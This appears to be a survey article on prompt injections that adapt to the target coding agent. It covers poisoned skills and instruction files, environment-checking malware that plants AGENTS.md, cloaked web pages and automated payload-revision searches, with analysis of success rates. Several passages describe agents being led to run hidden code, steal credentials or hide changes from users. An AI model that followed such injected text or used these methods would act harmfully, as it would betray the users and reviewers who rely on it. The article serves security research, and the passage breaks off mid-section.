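# Prompt injections that adapt to the target agent, and multi-stage attacks through documentation

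## What an adapting prompt injection is

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model. The attacker writes text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or developer. The term dates from 2022. The attack can do more harm now because many models work as agents. A coding agent reads files, runs commands and changes a project with little supervision, so text that misleads the model can lead to a stolen password or a tampered program. In an adapting prompt injection, the attacker tailors the text to the agent that will read it, or rewrites it after seeing how an agent responded.

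### From a request to a command

A coding agent consists of a language model and an agent framework. The model takes in text and produces text. The framework, which some developers call a "harness", is the software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools, permissions and sandbox (a confined area where commands run with limited access). Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, and OpenHands.

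*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the framework and the model take turns. The framework assembles a prompt and sends it to the model, which replies with either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a shell command. If the reply is a tool call, the framework runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle stops when the model replies with a message and no tool call.

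Suppose a developer downloads an unfamiliar project and asks an agent to get it running. The framework assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of tools, a note on the sandbox, the name of the current folder and, last, the developer's request. Nothing in the prompt describes what the project needs, so the model outputs a tool call to print the README, the introductory document that most projects include. The framework runs the call and appends the README's text to the prompt. That text includes an install command, and the model next outputs a call to run it. The framework checks its permission settings, perhaps gets the developer's approval, and runs the command. The command downloads new packages, and the framework adds the installer's output to the prompt. After a few more rounds, the model reports that the project works.

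Nothing went wrong there, but the developer never typed the install command and may never have seen it. A stranger wrote it in a document, and the agent ran it because that was the sensible way to do the job. An agent that ignored READMEs would be little use for setting up projects. Bolin explains that each new prompt in Codex begins with the whole previous prompt, so the README stays in the model's input for later decisions until the framework condenses the conversation to save space.

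### One context for instructions and data

A model's context is the text it works from at a given moment. In Claude Code, a single context holds the conversation, file contents, command output and system instructions, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. Frameworks mark which text is which. Codex, for example, gives each item a role, and the roles have an order of priority, with system text at the top. But Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* that the model processes everything between the markers as one sequence, and that untrusted text can imitate trusted text.

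SQL injection exploits a similar weakness in older software. An attacker types a database command into a field meant for data, and the database executes it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models allow no such separation. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Training can teach it to favour some parts over others, which lowers the risk without removing it. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and that designers should plan for the remaining risk.

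In direct prompt injection, the attacker types into the agent's own input, while in indirect prompt injection, the attacker places the text in material the agent reads while working, such as a file, a web page or a tool result. An outsider can normally reach somebody else's coding agent only by the indirect route.

The payload is the part of the attacker's content meant to cause the unwanted action. The rest may be good documentation. A payload can be material for the agent to copy rather than an order to follow. In *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) hid payloads in code examples and configuration templates, which agents copied and sometimes ran during ordinary tasks.

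### What an outsider can and cannot reach

Some of the files an agent reads are meant to guide it. An instruction file is a project file that the framework loads as guidance, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. It can cover where the relevant code is, which commands to run, and which files need special handling (Kearns, 2026, *Writing an effective AGENTS.md*). Agents automatically read the nearest such file, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which maintains the AGENTS.md format, and a large project may have dozens of them. A skill is a reusable package for one kind of task. In the Agent Skills format, it is a folder with a file of instructions and, optionally, scripts and reference documents. Claude Code shows the model a short description of each skill at the start of a session and loads the full text only when the skill is used.

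*Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) ranks attackers by their access. The least capable can post issues and comments on a project and publish documentation or web pages. The next level up can also publish tools and skills, including on official marketplaces. Neither can edit the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), intercept the user's messages or enter the user's machine except through the agent. Qu and colleagues similarly assume an attacker who can only publish a skill. In the threat model of *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026), the agent platform then distributes, installs and runs the skill. Attackers already publish malicious skills. *MalSkillBench* (2026) includes 703 from public registries and mentions a single campaign that uploaded 1,184 to one marketplace.

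The limits on the attacker are real, but attackers can partly get around them. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that automatically review pull requests, which are changes that contributors propose to a project. A contributor with no special rights could include an instruction file in the proposed change. The framework loaded that file before the review began and treated it as guidance from the project's operator. This let the attacker write text with nearly the same standing as the system prompt without changing the prompt itself. An attacker who cannot change a framework's instructions may still be able to read them. For example, Codex's code is public, including its instructions for individual models.

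There is a limit on the other side too, which published figures tend to hide. Qu and colleagues start from the point where the agent has already loaded the poisoned skill. The chance of harm to a given user is

P(harm) = P(agent loads the text) × P(attack succeeds, given that it does)

and their experiment measures only the second factor. They leave the first to future work.

### "Polymorphic", from viruses to prompts

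The word "polymorphic" comes from the history of computer viruses. *Computer Virus-Antivirus Coevolution* (Nachenberg, 1997) recounts how early antivirus programs searched files for a signature, a sequence of bytes unique to one virus and present in every copy of it. Virus writers responded by encrypting the body of the virus with a new key for each infection. The short routine that decrypted the body stayed the same, so scanners searched for that instead. A polymorphic virus changes this routine too. It carries a mutation engine, a program that writes a new decryption routine for each infection, so no two copies look alike but they all do the same thing.

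Mark Washburn made the first polymorphic virus from an older virus in 1990, before anyone used the word "polymorphic" for it, according to the history *1990 The Game Gets More Complex*. Symantec's *Understanding and Managing Polymorphic Viruses* (1996) dates the first widespread infections to 1991. Because the code under the encryption never changed, antivirus companies were eventually able to detect these viruses by running suspect programs inside a simulated computer and waiting for the virus to decrypt itself.

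By analogy with polymorphic malware, a polymorphic injection is a prompt injection whose form changes between uses or targets while the action the attacker wants stays the same. The analogy works less well for the defense, because a reworded injection has no fixed body underneath that a scanner could wait for. David C warns against filters for known bad phrases because an attacker can keep rephrasing without end.

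In practice the word covers three things, and they ask quite different things of an attacker.

The simplest kind of adaptation is varied wording. The attacker produces many versions of a payload so that neither a filter nor a human reviewer can recognise it by its form. Qu and colleagues started with 81 skills written by experts and had a language model expand them to 1,070. The model changed the disguise and often the attack technique, and any result too similar to an existing one was discarded. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the agent that will read the text.

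An adaptive attack is one revised in light of the defence or the agent's earlier responses. To revise from feedback, the attacker tries a payload, watches what the agent does and rewrites it. This requires seeing the real agent's responses or having a copy of the agent to practise on. *IterInject* (2026) automates this process, and 616 of its 635 successful attacks achieved more than the starting text did alone.

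An attacker who selects a payload by framework or version has to know or guess which agent will read it. A payload written or picked for one framework, model or version is a target-specific injection. In the simplest case, the attacker only chooses a file name. The instruction files in *GitInject* are called CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md, depending on which company's agent is meant to load them. Versions can also differ in ways that matter to an attacker. From version 2.1.283 of Claude Code, interactive terminal sessions start by default in a mode where a classifier reviews most actions and blocks risky ones without asking the user. In earlier versions, that was the default only on certain subscription plans. After an update, a payload that relied on a hurried developer clicking "approve" may have to get past the classifier instead.

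An attack can combine all three, but evidence about one does not apply to the others. A filter may catch a thousand rewordings prepared in advance and still fail against an attacker who can see whether each attempt was blocked and try again. Testing the filter on those rewordings is a static test, which uses a fixed list of attacks written without regard to the defence.

The vocabulary can confuse readers in two other ways. "Polymorphic prompt" is also the name of a defence in which the developer randomises the separators in the prompt, described in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) and its successor, *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (2026). And much of the writing on AI and polymorphism is about malicious programs that a language model rewrites. For example, in *The Infinite Mutation Engine?* (2026), Hortea, Varlese and colleagues had Claude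 Opus 4.6 write the same data-stealing program repeatedly and measured how much the code varied. In that kind of attack, the attacker uses the model to fool a malware scanner, whereas a prompt injection is meant to fool the model itself.

### What a success rate counts

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal. Researchers choose their own definition of the goal, and often of an attempt, so the rate in one study can be several times the rate in another even when the attacks are equally dangerous.

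Qu and colleagues show this within a single set of runs. They gave Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, a routine request alongside each of the 1,070 poisoned skills. In 919 runs the agent refused or the framework stopped the task. In 119 the model wrote out the malicious code or configuration without running it, in 25 the agent ran it, and 7 runs broke down. The success rate is 13.5% counting everything the model wrote, but 2.3% counting only what ran. The higher figure better reflects how often the payload fooled the model, and the lower one what happened on the machine during the session. Code left in a file may still do damage if somebody runs it later.

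Other researchers count an attack as successful at an earlier point. A scoring rubric in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) accepts any step toward the attacker's goal, even a first tool call when the attack needs several, so it measures whether the model tried. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) requires the model to call the right tool with almost exactly the right arguments, but it scores only the single model turn after the injection, so it doesn't measure what the call would have done. The public competition in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) set criteria for both the action and the agent's visible reply. One judge checked that the agent had carried out the action, and another checked the reply, for example for whether it concealed the injection from the user.

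A tool call that runs may still achieve nothing, and simulations are poor at predicting when this will happen. Isbarov and colleagues tried 69 attack routes on live GitHub systems, and 14 worked. AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated tools, predicted 12 successes, but only 4 of them were real, and it missed the other 10. In some of the missed cases, the model obeyed the injected text, but the simulated shell returned nothing where the real machine held a login credential. The false alarms occurred because the simulation lacked the sandbox and network limits that stopped those attacks on the real systems. Isbarov and colleagues note that AgentDojo was not designed to imitate this setting.

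The choice of judge matters most in borderline cases. In *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026), two ways of judging the same 14,560 runs gave similar rates of full success, 5.6% and 5.3%, but the rates were 7.6% and 12.6% when partial compliance was included.

Success rates also depend on how attempts are counted. The competition divided successes by all chats, while *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for web-browsing agents, allowed up to 64 attempts on each task and counted the task as lost if any of them worked. Against the model Kimi K2, the original injections succeeded on 0.59% of tasks, and the revised ones on 95%. Some of that increase comes from repeated attempts. An attack with a 0.59% chance per try gets through at least once in 64 independent tries with probability 1 − (1 − 0.0059)^64, or about 32%, and less if some tasks are harder than others. Revision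 has to account for most of the rest. For Claude Sonnet 5, the same calculation gives 73%, well above the 31% that the attackers reached, so we can't separate the effect of revision from that of repeated attempts using these totals. Success also varied widely with the attack's goal. Attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded on 41% of tasks when they only had to alter its answer, and on 8% when they had to change something in the application.

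Failed runs can also make a system look safer than it is. In Qu and colleagues' comparison of eight setups, Codex with GPT-5.4 had the lowest attack success rate, at 11.6%, counting code that was either written or run. But 61% of the Codex runs ended in timeouts or other technical errors and were still included in the denominator. Among the 417 runs that finished, the rate was about 30%. Qu and colleagues call the published figure a lower bound, and it is not evidence that Codex was the safest of the eight.

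## Judging whether different agents need different payloads

The same poisoned text can work on one agent and fail on another, but this does not by itself mean that an attacker needs a separate payload for each. One agent may simply be weaker than another against everything. The attacker can then use the same text everywhere and accept fewer successes in some places. Tailoring pays when the payloads that work best on one agent differ from those that work best on another:

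gain from tailoring = average success when each agent gets its own best payload − average success of the best single payload

Suppose payload A succeeds 40% of the time on one agent and never on a second, while payload B does the reverse. An attacker who uses only one of them averages 20% across the two agents, and an attacker who matches payload to agent averages 40%. If a third payload, C, succeeds 40% of the time on both agents, matching gives no advantage over using C alone. An overall success rate for each agent isn't enough to tell whether the agents need different payloads, because it doesn't show which payloads worked on which agent.

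### One set of poisoned skills on eight setups

Qu and colleagues ran the same 1,070 poisoned skills on four frameworks and five models. They call the attack document-driven implicit payload execution and the whole project PoisonedSkills. The payload is a code example or template that the model is meant to copy, so the text contains no suspicious instruction for the model to refuse.

Some of the skills disguise data theft as usage reporting or a security audit. Some hide error messages so that the real task finishes normally, and some give the attacker's server a name that looks internal to the company. For comparison, Qu and colleagues also wrote plain instructions telling the agent to take an extra action after finishing its task. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed none of these in 1,070 attempts, but it ran 25 of the poisoned examples. The plain instructions are a weak baseline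 because blunt requests are probably the easiest kind to refuse, and Qu and colleagues leave subtler ones to future work.

Every run began with a request to process a file using the skill in question. Sonnet 4.6 classified the transcripts, and two security experts who reviewed a tenth of them largely agreed with it (Cohen's kappa was 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). Each apparent success was rerun at least three times and counted only if most of the reruns gave the same result.

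| Framework | Model | Refused | Written, not run | Run | Failed runs | Run, as a share of completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Sonnet 4.6 | 85.9% | 11.1% | 2.3% | 0.7% | 2.4% |
| Claude Code | GLM-4.7 | 81.9% | 14.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 2.5% |
| Claude Code | MiniMax-M2.5 | 78.0% | 7.2% | 13.3% | 1.5% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands | Sonnet 4.6 | 65.4% | 11.2% | 10.7% | 12.6% | 12.3% |
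| OpenHands | GLM-4.7 | 56.4% | 6.4% | 27.1% | 10.1% | 30.1% |
| OpenHands | MiniMax-M2.5 | 8.5% | 1.5% | 25.5% | 64.5% | 71.8% |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 27.4% | 7.8% | 3.8% | 61.0% | 9.8% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.4% | 9.8% | 4.2% | 6.5% | 4.5% |

Three models were tested under both Claude Code and OpenHands. Claude Code adds checks such as permission review and limits on file paths, whereas OpenHands relies on the model to refuse. With GLM-4.7, 2.4% of payloads ran under Claude Code and 27.1% under OpenHands. With Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 2.3% and 10.7%. The MiniMax-M2.5 figures are harder to use because almost two thirds of its OpenHands runs failed. As with Codex, the published rate is therefore a lower bound, but the 72% rate among completed runs may be just as misleading, since those runs may not resemble the ones that failed.

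Qu and colleagues also compared how each payload fared under the two frameworks. With GLM-4.7, 219 payloads that ended in a refusal under Claude Code ran under OpenHands, compared with only 5 with Sonnet 4.6. They conclude that a well-trained model makes the framework's protections nearly redundant. This is hard to reconcile with their table, in which Sonnet's rate more than quadruples under OpenHands. Of the 115 payloads that ran with Sonnet under OpenHands, at most 25 had also run under Claude Code, 5 had ended in refusals there, and at most 7 belonged to runs that broke down. The remaining 78 or more must be payloads that Sonnet had written out under Claude Code but the agent had not run. So for Sonnet, changing the framework mostly affected what happened after the payload had already fooled the model.

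The attacker didn't have to change a word in either case. The comparison is also observational, and the two frameworks differ in their instructions, tools and permission checks, so the results can't show which difference mattered. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (2026) is better designed to show this because it runs the same coding agent with its built-in protections on and then off.

Some weaknesses do call for content made for one framework. Qu and colleagues reported flaws to the vendors of all four, who acknowledged them:

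- Codex's sandbox allowed the agent to write package-manager settings inside the project folder, where they could redirect later installations.
- Gemini CLI automatically trusted the project folder when it ran without a user present, so a settings file in the project could approve tools in advance.
- Claude Code treated skill content as instructions without a dedicated permission prompt.
- OpenHands did not mark text from the project as untrusted.

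Two of the reports led to fixes. The OpenHands developers added a warning about project text to the system prompt, and the agent then refused the 3 payloads that had previously run. The Gemini CLI developers removed permissions. A settings file written for Gemini CLI would not work against Codex, so an attacker who relies on such a flaw has to know which agent they are targeting.

### How far the successes overlap

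The results for three models under Claude Code show how often a payload that beats one model beats the others. Counting code that was either written or run, 144 samples got past Sonnet 4.6, 180 got past GLM-4.7 and 219 got past MiniMax-M2.5. These are 13.5%, 16.8% and 20.5% of the 1,070. If success on one model gave no information about the others, the number expected to get past all three would be

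1,070 × 0.135 × 0.168 × 0.205 ≈ 5

If the models instead differed only in strictness, all 144 samples that got past Sonnet would also have gotten past the other two, but Qu and colleagues report that 17 got past all three.

That is more than three times the 5 expected under independence, so some payloads work well against models in general. But it is still much closer to 5 than to 144, and about seven in eight of the samples that got past Sonnet failed against at least one of the other models. An attacker who has tested a payload on only one model therefore knows fairly little about how well it will work against others.

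Some of the disagreement may be chance. Qu and colleagues describe repeat runs for apparent successes but not for refusals. A payload that works half the time could easily count as a success on one model and a refusal on another, even if both were equally vulnerable. But the disguises also seem to matter. Qu and colleagues list 11 payloads that succeeded only with Sonnet, and 10 of them posed as tools for running servers or setting up software environments. One claimed to process PDFs but changed a package manager's settings. Sonnet went ahead and explained the new files to the user, while GLM-4.7 pointed out that the skill had little to do with PDFs and asked for clarification.

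Despite the low overlap, an attacker doesn't always need to tailor payloads. One payload, a nine-line script that changes where Python's package installer looks for packages, ran with all three models under Claude Code. An attacker who has that script gains nothing by tailoring across these three models. Finding it took a thousand attempts and access to all three models, which anyone who can pay for the runs could manage. Tailoring would help more against an agent that resists every general payload, or once scanners can detect the general ones.

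The same numbers matter to a defender who has several models vet an action and blocks it unless all of them approve. Multiplying the three bypass rates gives 0.5%, but 1.6% of attacks bypassed all three models. The rate for a review panel may be even higher, because the three models were carrying out a task rather than reviewing one, and Qu and colleagues did not select the samples to beat all three. An attacker who knew about the panel would start from the 17 samples that beat all three models.

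Writing a payload for a particular model doesn't guarantee the best result on that model either. *NameTrap* (2026) studies a related attack in which misleading variable names lead a coding agent to write insecure code. Bait built with one version of Qwen-3.5 worked 32% of the time on that model, 50% of the time on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and never on GPT-5.4-mini. Bait built with a much smaller Qwen model worked 20% of the time on that model and 100% of the time on a Qwen model many times larger. On seven of the other eight models tested, it never worked.

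### The same text under other frameworks

Kan, Luo and colleagues (2026) found a sharper contrast between frameworks in *Beyond Prompt Injection*. They ran one model, GLM-5.3-Flash, in seven frameworks. They gave the agent a tool for tidying text and added instructions to the tool's description asking for an extra, unauthorised call. Claude Code made the extra call in 297 of 300 tasks. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, made it in none of 300, although the added instructions were present in both. Kan and colleagues suggest that the frameworks' own prompts affect whether the model treats such instructions as part of the normal procedure, but they did not test this.

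Claude Code was the stricter framework in the skills experiment and the more compliant one here. Part of the reason may be that Kan and colleagues' test software approved individual tool calls whenever a framework asked for confirmation. Approval prompts therefore could not stop anything, and the experiment measured only how the framework affected the model's choice. The two experiments also used different models and different routes into the agent. How well a framework resists injected text can evidently depend on how the text reaches the agent.

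A compliant agent also doesn't always give the attacker what they want. In 100 of the Claude Code tasks, the attack aimed to replace a research note with specified text. The agent changed the file every time but wrote that text in only 23 cases.

Kan and colleagues did not go on to write a payload for OpenCode. Their result shows that text that works on one agent can fail completely on another, but it doesn't show whether OpenCode resists this kind of attack or whether different wording would have worked.

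*Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) comes closer to testing this. The study refined malicious text against OpenHands running Qwen3-Coder-30B, then tried it on other frameworks running the same model, and finally on agents with a different framework and model. The paper attributes the variation between frameworks mainly to differences in their system prompts and in how they arrange the model's input. An agent's general ability was a poor guide to its vulnerability, with a correlation of −0.186 between the two across frameworks.

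Average scores can hide differences of this kind. The *AgentCanary* benchmark (2026) ran the same tasks on eight models in three frameworks, and the frameworks' average scores were nearly equal, at 51.8 for OpenClaw, 50.4 for Hermes and 52.3 for NanoClaw. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored higher under OpenClaw than under Hermes (59.0 and 43.8), while GLM-5 scored higher under Hermes (71.7, compared with 62.3 under OpenClaw). The scores combine safety with awareness of the attack and completion of the user's task, so they are not attack success rates. DeepSeek lost some points under Hermes because the framework's stricter tool permissions made its runs end early.

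Comparisons of finished products involve additional factors. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, rated Claude Code's risk as low to medium, Cursor's as medium to high and Cline's as high. They based the ratings on published vulnerabilities and on features such as approval prompts, so the ratings help with choosing a product but provide little evidence of whether a payload that works on one tool would work on another.

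There is also good evidence that different agents don't need different payloads. In 2025 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built an investment assistant twice, once in CrewAI and once in AutoGen, two open-source frameworks for building applications from several cooperating agents. Both versions had the same instructions, models and tools. Unit 42 tried nine attacks on each and found most of the weaknesses "largely framework-agnostic". The attacks succeeded because of loosely written instructions, tools with too much access and missing checks on tool inputs. In one, the attacker asked for another customer's transaction by its number, and the tool returned it because the database didn't check who was asking.

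Unit 42 found the same flaws in CrewAI and AutoGen, but this finding is narrower than it may seem, because reaching the flaws sometimes took small changes in wording. The study listed the attacker's input separately for each framework and adjusted some of it to match how each one hands off tasks. CrewAI's lead agent "delegates" tasks to other agents, while AutoGen's uses tools that "transfer" them. Also, in eight of the nine attacks, the attacker was a user typing directly into the assistant. Only one was an indirect prompt injection, through a web page.

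*Breaking the Code* (2025) reports a similarly stable pattern for GPT-4.1 under SWE-Agent, Codex and OpenHands, again with malicious requests typed directly to the agent. *EVOMAL* (2026), which is closer to indirect injection, concerns coding agents that write new skills for themselves, using existing skills as examples. Eight planted skills led the agent to build a data-stealing payload into the skill it wrote. The researchers designed the attack on mini-SWE, a small framework, and it also worked on OpenHands and Claude Code with the same planted skills. They changed only the number of turns the agent could take. They had switched off Claude Code's permission prompts, so this result doesn't show that the attack would work against a framework's full set of protections.

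Together, these studies suggest that an attack transfers well between agents when it relies on something most agents do, such as copying an example or using a tool with too much access, and less well when it depends on how a framework presents text to the model or on which actions need approval.

### Wording and placement

In their experiments on automated code review, Isbarov and colleagues separated a payload's wording from where the agent finds it. They used two attacks, one to steal a login credential and one to make the reviewer overlook a security flaw. Each appeared either in an instruction file or in the description of the proposed change. Claude Opus 4.8 then wrote ten paraphrases of each version, keeping the goal but changing the phrasing, the order of sections and the harmless text around the instruction.

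All 20 paraphrases in the instruction file succeeded, and all 20 in the description failed, as the originals had. Each paraphrase was run only once, in one workflow and on one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ten failures out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 28%. Even so, the outcome changed with where the text was placed, and rewording it made no visible difference.

The pattern holds for other models, though less consistently. Isbarov and colleagues made fourteen comparisons, each testing the same payload in an instruction file and in a description, using the seven models on which at least one instruction-file attack had succeeded. The payload worked only from the file in ten comparisons and from both places in the other four.

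The platform running the agent can also affect whether a payload works. Isbarov and colleagues adapted the two Claude Code attacks to GitLab and to an agent on Hugging Face. Both attacks worked from the instruction file in all five runs on each of the three platforms. The credential theft also worked from the description in all five runs on Hugging Face, but failed from the description on GitHub and GitLab. They suspect that the Hugging Face agent gave the description the same standing as the instruction file, but they did not examine the agent to confirm this.

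This lets an attacker tailor a payload with very little effort by choosing the right file name. An attacker who doesn't know the target agent can add several instruction files to the same proposed change. A defender who protects only the current agent's instruction file will have a gap as soon as a colleague tries a different agent.

### How content can be matched to its reader

An attacker can often find out which agent will read the text, because projects that use automated review usually keep the configuration in a public file that names the agent. In September 2026, Isbarov and colleagues found about 30,300 such files on GitHub that mention Anthropic's review tool, 2,200 that mention OpenAI's and 1,600 that mention Google's.

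Malicious code that already runs on the machine can check its surroundings instead. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a demonstration against Codex in which the company's own security testers wrote a malicious Go library. The library checked for an environment variable (a named setting available to running programs) found in Codex's containers. It wrote an AGENTS.md file into the project if the variable was present, and otherwise behaved normally. When a developer asked Codex to change a greeting, the agent read the new file and added a five-minute delay to the program. The file also contained instructions not to mention the delay, and to leave a comment asking any AI that summarised the change to omit it too.

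Because of the check, someone who tested the library on an ordinary computer would have seen nothing wrong. The text itself needed little tailoring, since other agents also read AGENTS.md. The main limitation is that the attacker already had code running in the build environment and could have done damage without the agent. According to the post's summary, which NVIDIA labels as AI-generated, OpenAI judged the added risk to be small for this reason.

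Criminals used the same idea in August 2025, when they published malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software. The installation script searched the developer's machine for AI agents, including Claude Code and Gemini CLI, and prompted any it found to look for sensitive files. The script tailored how it launched each agent, using that agent's own option for skipping approval. It passed its instructions to the agent directly instead of hiding them in a document.

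A website can also send AI agents a different page from the one people see. *A Whole New World* (2025) describes a server that checks the technical traits of each visitor's browser, known as its fingerprint. If the fingerprint looks like an AI agent's, the server returns a version of the page with a hidden injection, while people and ordinary scanners get a harmless version. A developer who opens the same link to check it may therefore see a clean page.

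Telling one agent from another is harder than telling agents from people. Wang (2026), in *FP-Agent*, recorded seven browsing agents and human users as they booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum on a test site. Browser fingerprints did not separate the agents well because several shared the same traits, but typing, scrolling and mouse movements distinguished them from people and from each other. A site has to watch a visitor for a while to collect this behavioural evidence, so it could tailor later pages but not the first one. Wang studied detection as a way of controlling automated traffic and did not test injections, so the experiment does not show whether recognising an agent would make an attack more successful.

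### What a new version changes

A framework update can break a payload, or open a new route for one, by changing any of several parts of the framework, of which tools are the simplest case. The web-page attack that Unit 42 demonstrated assumed that the attacker knew the name and input format of the assistant's web-reading tool. If an update renamed the tool, the attacker might have to rewrite that payload, but a poisoned code example that never mentions a tool would not need rewriting.

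Changes to a framework's standing instructions can matter as much, as the OpenHands warning suggests. That fix is the closest example here to a comparison of two versions, but the evidence for it comes from only three payloads. Permissions also change, as when Claude Code made its classifier the default for interactive sessions.

Updates can also add places where an attacker can put instructions. During their study, Isbarov and colleagues saw the set of trusted project files grow from Markdown documents to include custom commands, and then custom tools written in Python and TypeScript. They did not test attacks through the newer kinds of file, but a filter that blocks only the Markdown files would miss any such attack.

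The model may change at the same time, which can have a large effect on its own. Isbarov and colleagues kept the review workflow the same and changed only the model. Both instruction-file attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5, and both failed against Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. Newer models were not always safer, since both attacks succeeded against Gemini 3.1 Pro as well as the two older Gemini models. Two attacks per model are too few to establish a trend, but the results show that a change in results after an update may have nothing to do with the framework.

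None of these studies runs two releases of one framework on the same model, so none measures the effect of the framework's version alone. Kan and colleagues, for instance, tested one release of each of their seven frameworks, including version 2.1.284 of Claude Code. A proper test would run the same payloads several times on both releases with the same model and compare the results for each payload, because the overall success rate could stay the same while some payloads stopped working and others started.

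It is also unclear how often an outsider could learn the agent's version. The agents in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) revealed their browser's version to the websites they visited, but many releases of an agent framework can use the same browser version. A malicious program on the developer's machine, like the one in the Nx attack, could read the agent's version directly, while someone writing a public README would normally have to guess it.

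## How payloads are revised from an agent's responses

Several research teams have automated adaptive attacks, which turns writing a payload into a search.

### The search loop

Every such search repeats the same cycle. In each trial, a program puts the current version of the payload, called the candidate, in a file, email or tool result and runs the agent on an ordinary task. The program then scores the outcome or diagnoses why the attempt failed, and uses the result to revise the candidate. The search ends when a candidate works or the program reaches its limit on attempts.

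In *IterInject*, Chen, Chen and colleagues write the revision step as

next payload = M(current payload, diagnosis, history)

where M is a language model and the history holds every earlier version with its diagnosis. The attacker in this design can't see the system prompt, the user's request or the model's weights, but can see the agent's tool calls and replies.

The first candidate payload combines the action the attacker wants with a disguise, such as a fake error report. Chen and colleagues took their disguises from strategies that people had used in the public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*. After each trial, the program uses fixed rules to classify the outcome as success, partial success, detected or ignored. It checks the agent's tool calls for the target action and the agent's reply for words typical of refusal. A detected payload,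 which the agent refused, needs a better disguise, while an ignored one needs to be more insistent.

The four outcomes are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. After each target, the program adds each disguise's average score to that disguise's running total. It then tries the disguises with the highest totals first on the next target. It can also write new disguises from its failures. The limit was seven versions of a payload on AgentDojo and ten on InjecAgent, another benchmark for agents with tools. The program usually dropped a disguise after three versions without improvement.

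### How much revision adds

Chen and colleagues tested their method on four models and compared it with the unrevised text that comes with each benchmark and with AgentVigil, an earlier automated attack that applies general edits such as shortening and rephrasing. AgentVigil's code isn't public, so they rebuilt it from the published description. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Model | AgentDojo, unrevised | AgentDojo, AgentVigil | AgentDojo, IterInject | InjecAgent, unrevised | InjecAgent, AgentVigil | InjecAgent, IterInject |
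|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 11.6 | 18.2 | 17.5 | 0.0 | 18.2 | 33.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 16.1 | 23.1 | 26.5 | 2.0 | 44.8 | 44.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 32.9 | 39.2 | 47.8 | 3.2 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 26.3 | 29.0 | 32.4 | 3.6 | 53.6 | 64.5 |

Revision accounted for a much larger share of IterInject's successes on InjecAgent than on AgentDojo. On AgentDojo, IterInject succeeded in 633 of 2,040 cases. The original text was enough in 443 of those, and revision added the other 190 after an average of 2.3 changes. On InjecAgent, the original text almost never worked, so nearly all the successes came from revision.

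The InjecAgent total of 635 successes, cited earlier, is also somewhat high. It matches the published rates only if it includes thefts in which the agent retrieved the data but never sent it to the attacker. Excluding these incomplete thefts, as the table does, lowers the total to 577.

IterInject's lead over AgentVigil may partly reflect extra attempts. Its published algorithm allows up to 70 attempts per AgentDojo case (ten disguises, with up to seven versions of each), whereas AgentVigil had seven rounds of three rewrites. The reported averages cover only successful cases, so they leave out the attempts used on failed ones.

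Chen and colleagues also switched parts of the method on and off, using Qwen3.5-27B on InjecAgent. For attacks that aim for a single harmful action, the plain instruction never worked. Revision alone raised the success rate to 18.3%, a disguise alone to 24.2%, and the two together to 66.7%. The history made little difference to these attacks, but it raised the rate of completed data thefts from 34.4% to 60.2%. A theft takes two steps, and they suggest the history helps because the optimiser can track which step has already worked. They never removed the four-way diagnosis by itself, so its contribution is unknown.

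To see what revision changes inside the model, the researchers measured attention, the weight the model gives to each part of its input. Revised payloads received more attention in the middle-to-late layers. Blocking attention to the payload in those layers changed the agent's tool calls in 9 of 28 successful attacks, compared with 4 for earlier layers and 3 for later ones. The counts are small, but they fit the idea that a payload has to compete with the user's request for influence.

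Revising the payload helps an attacker much less when the target model resists injection well. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) tested an attacker that rewrites a benchmark's standard injection up to 600 times. Against Qwen3.6-35B, it raised the success rate from 10.4% to 68.2% of scenarios. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, the standard injection succeeded in 4 of 97 scenarios, and none of the four adaptive attackers tested succeeded in more than 6. One of the two searches that reached 6 needed about 44,500 runs of the agent.

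These numbers come from an attacker who knew the user's task and could retry hundreds of times, so they overstate what an outsider could achieve with the same tools. A better-equipped attacker might exceed them, since a mid-sized open model wrote the payloads for these searches.

### Which searches work on agents

In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr compared payload searches that need the target model's weights with searches that need only its responses.

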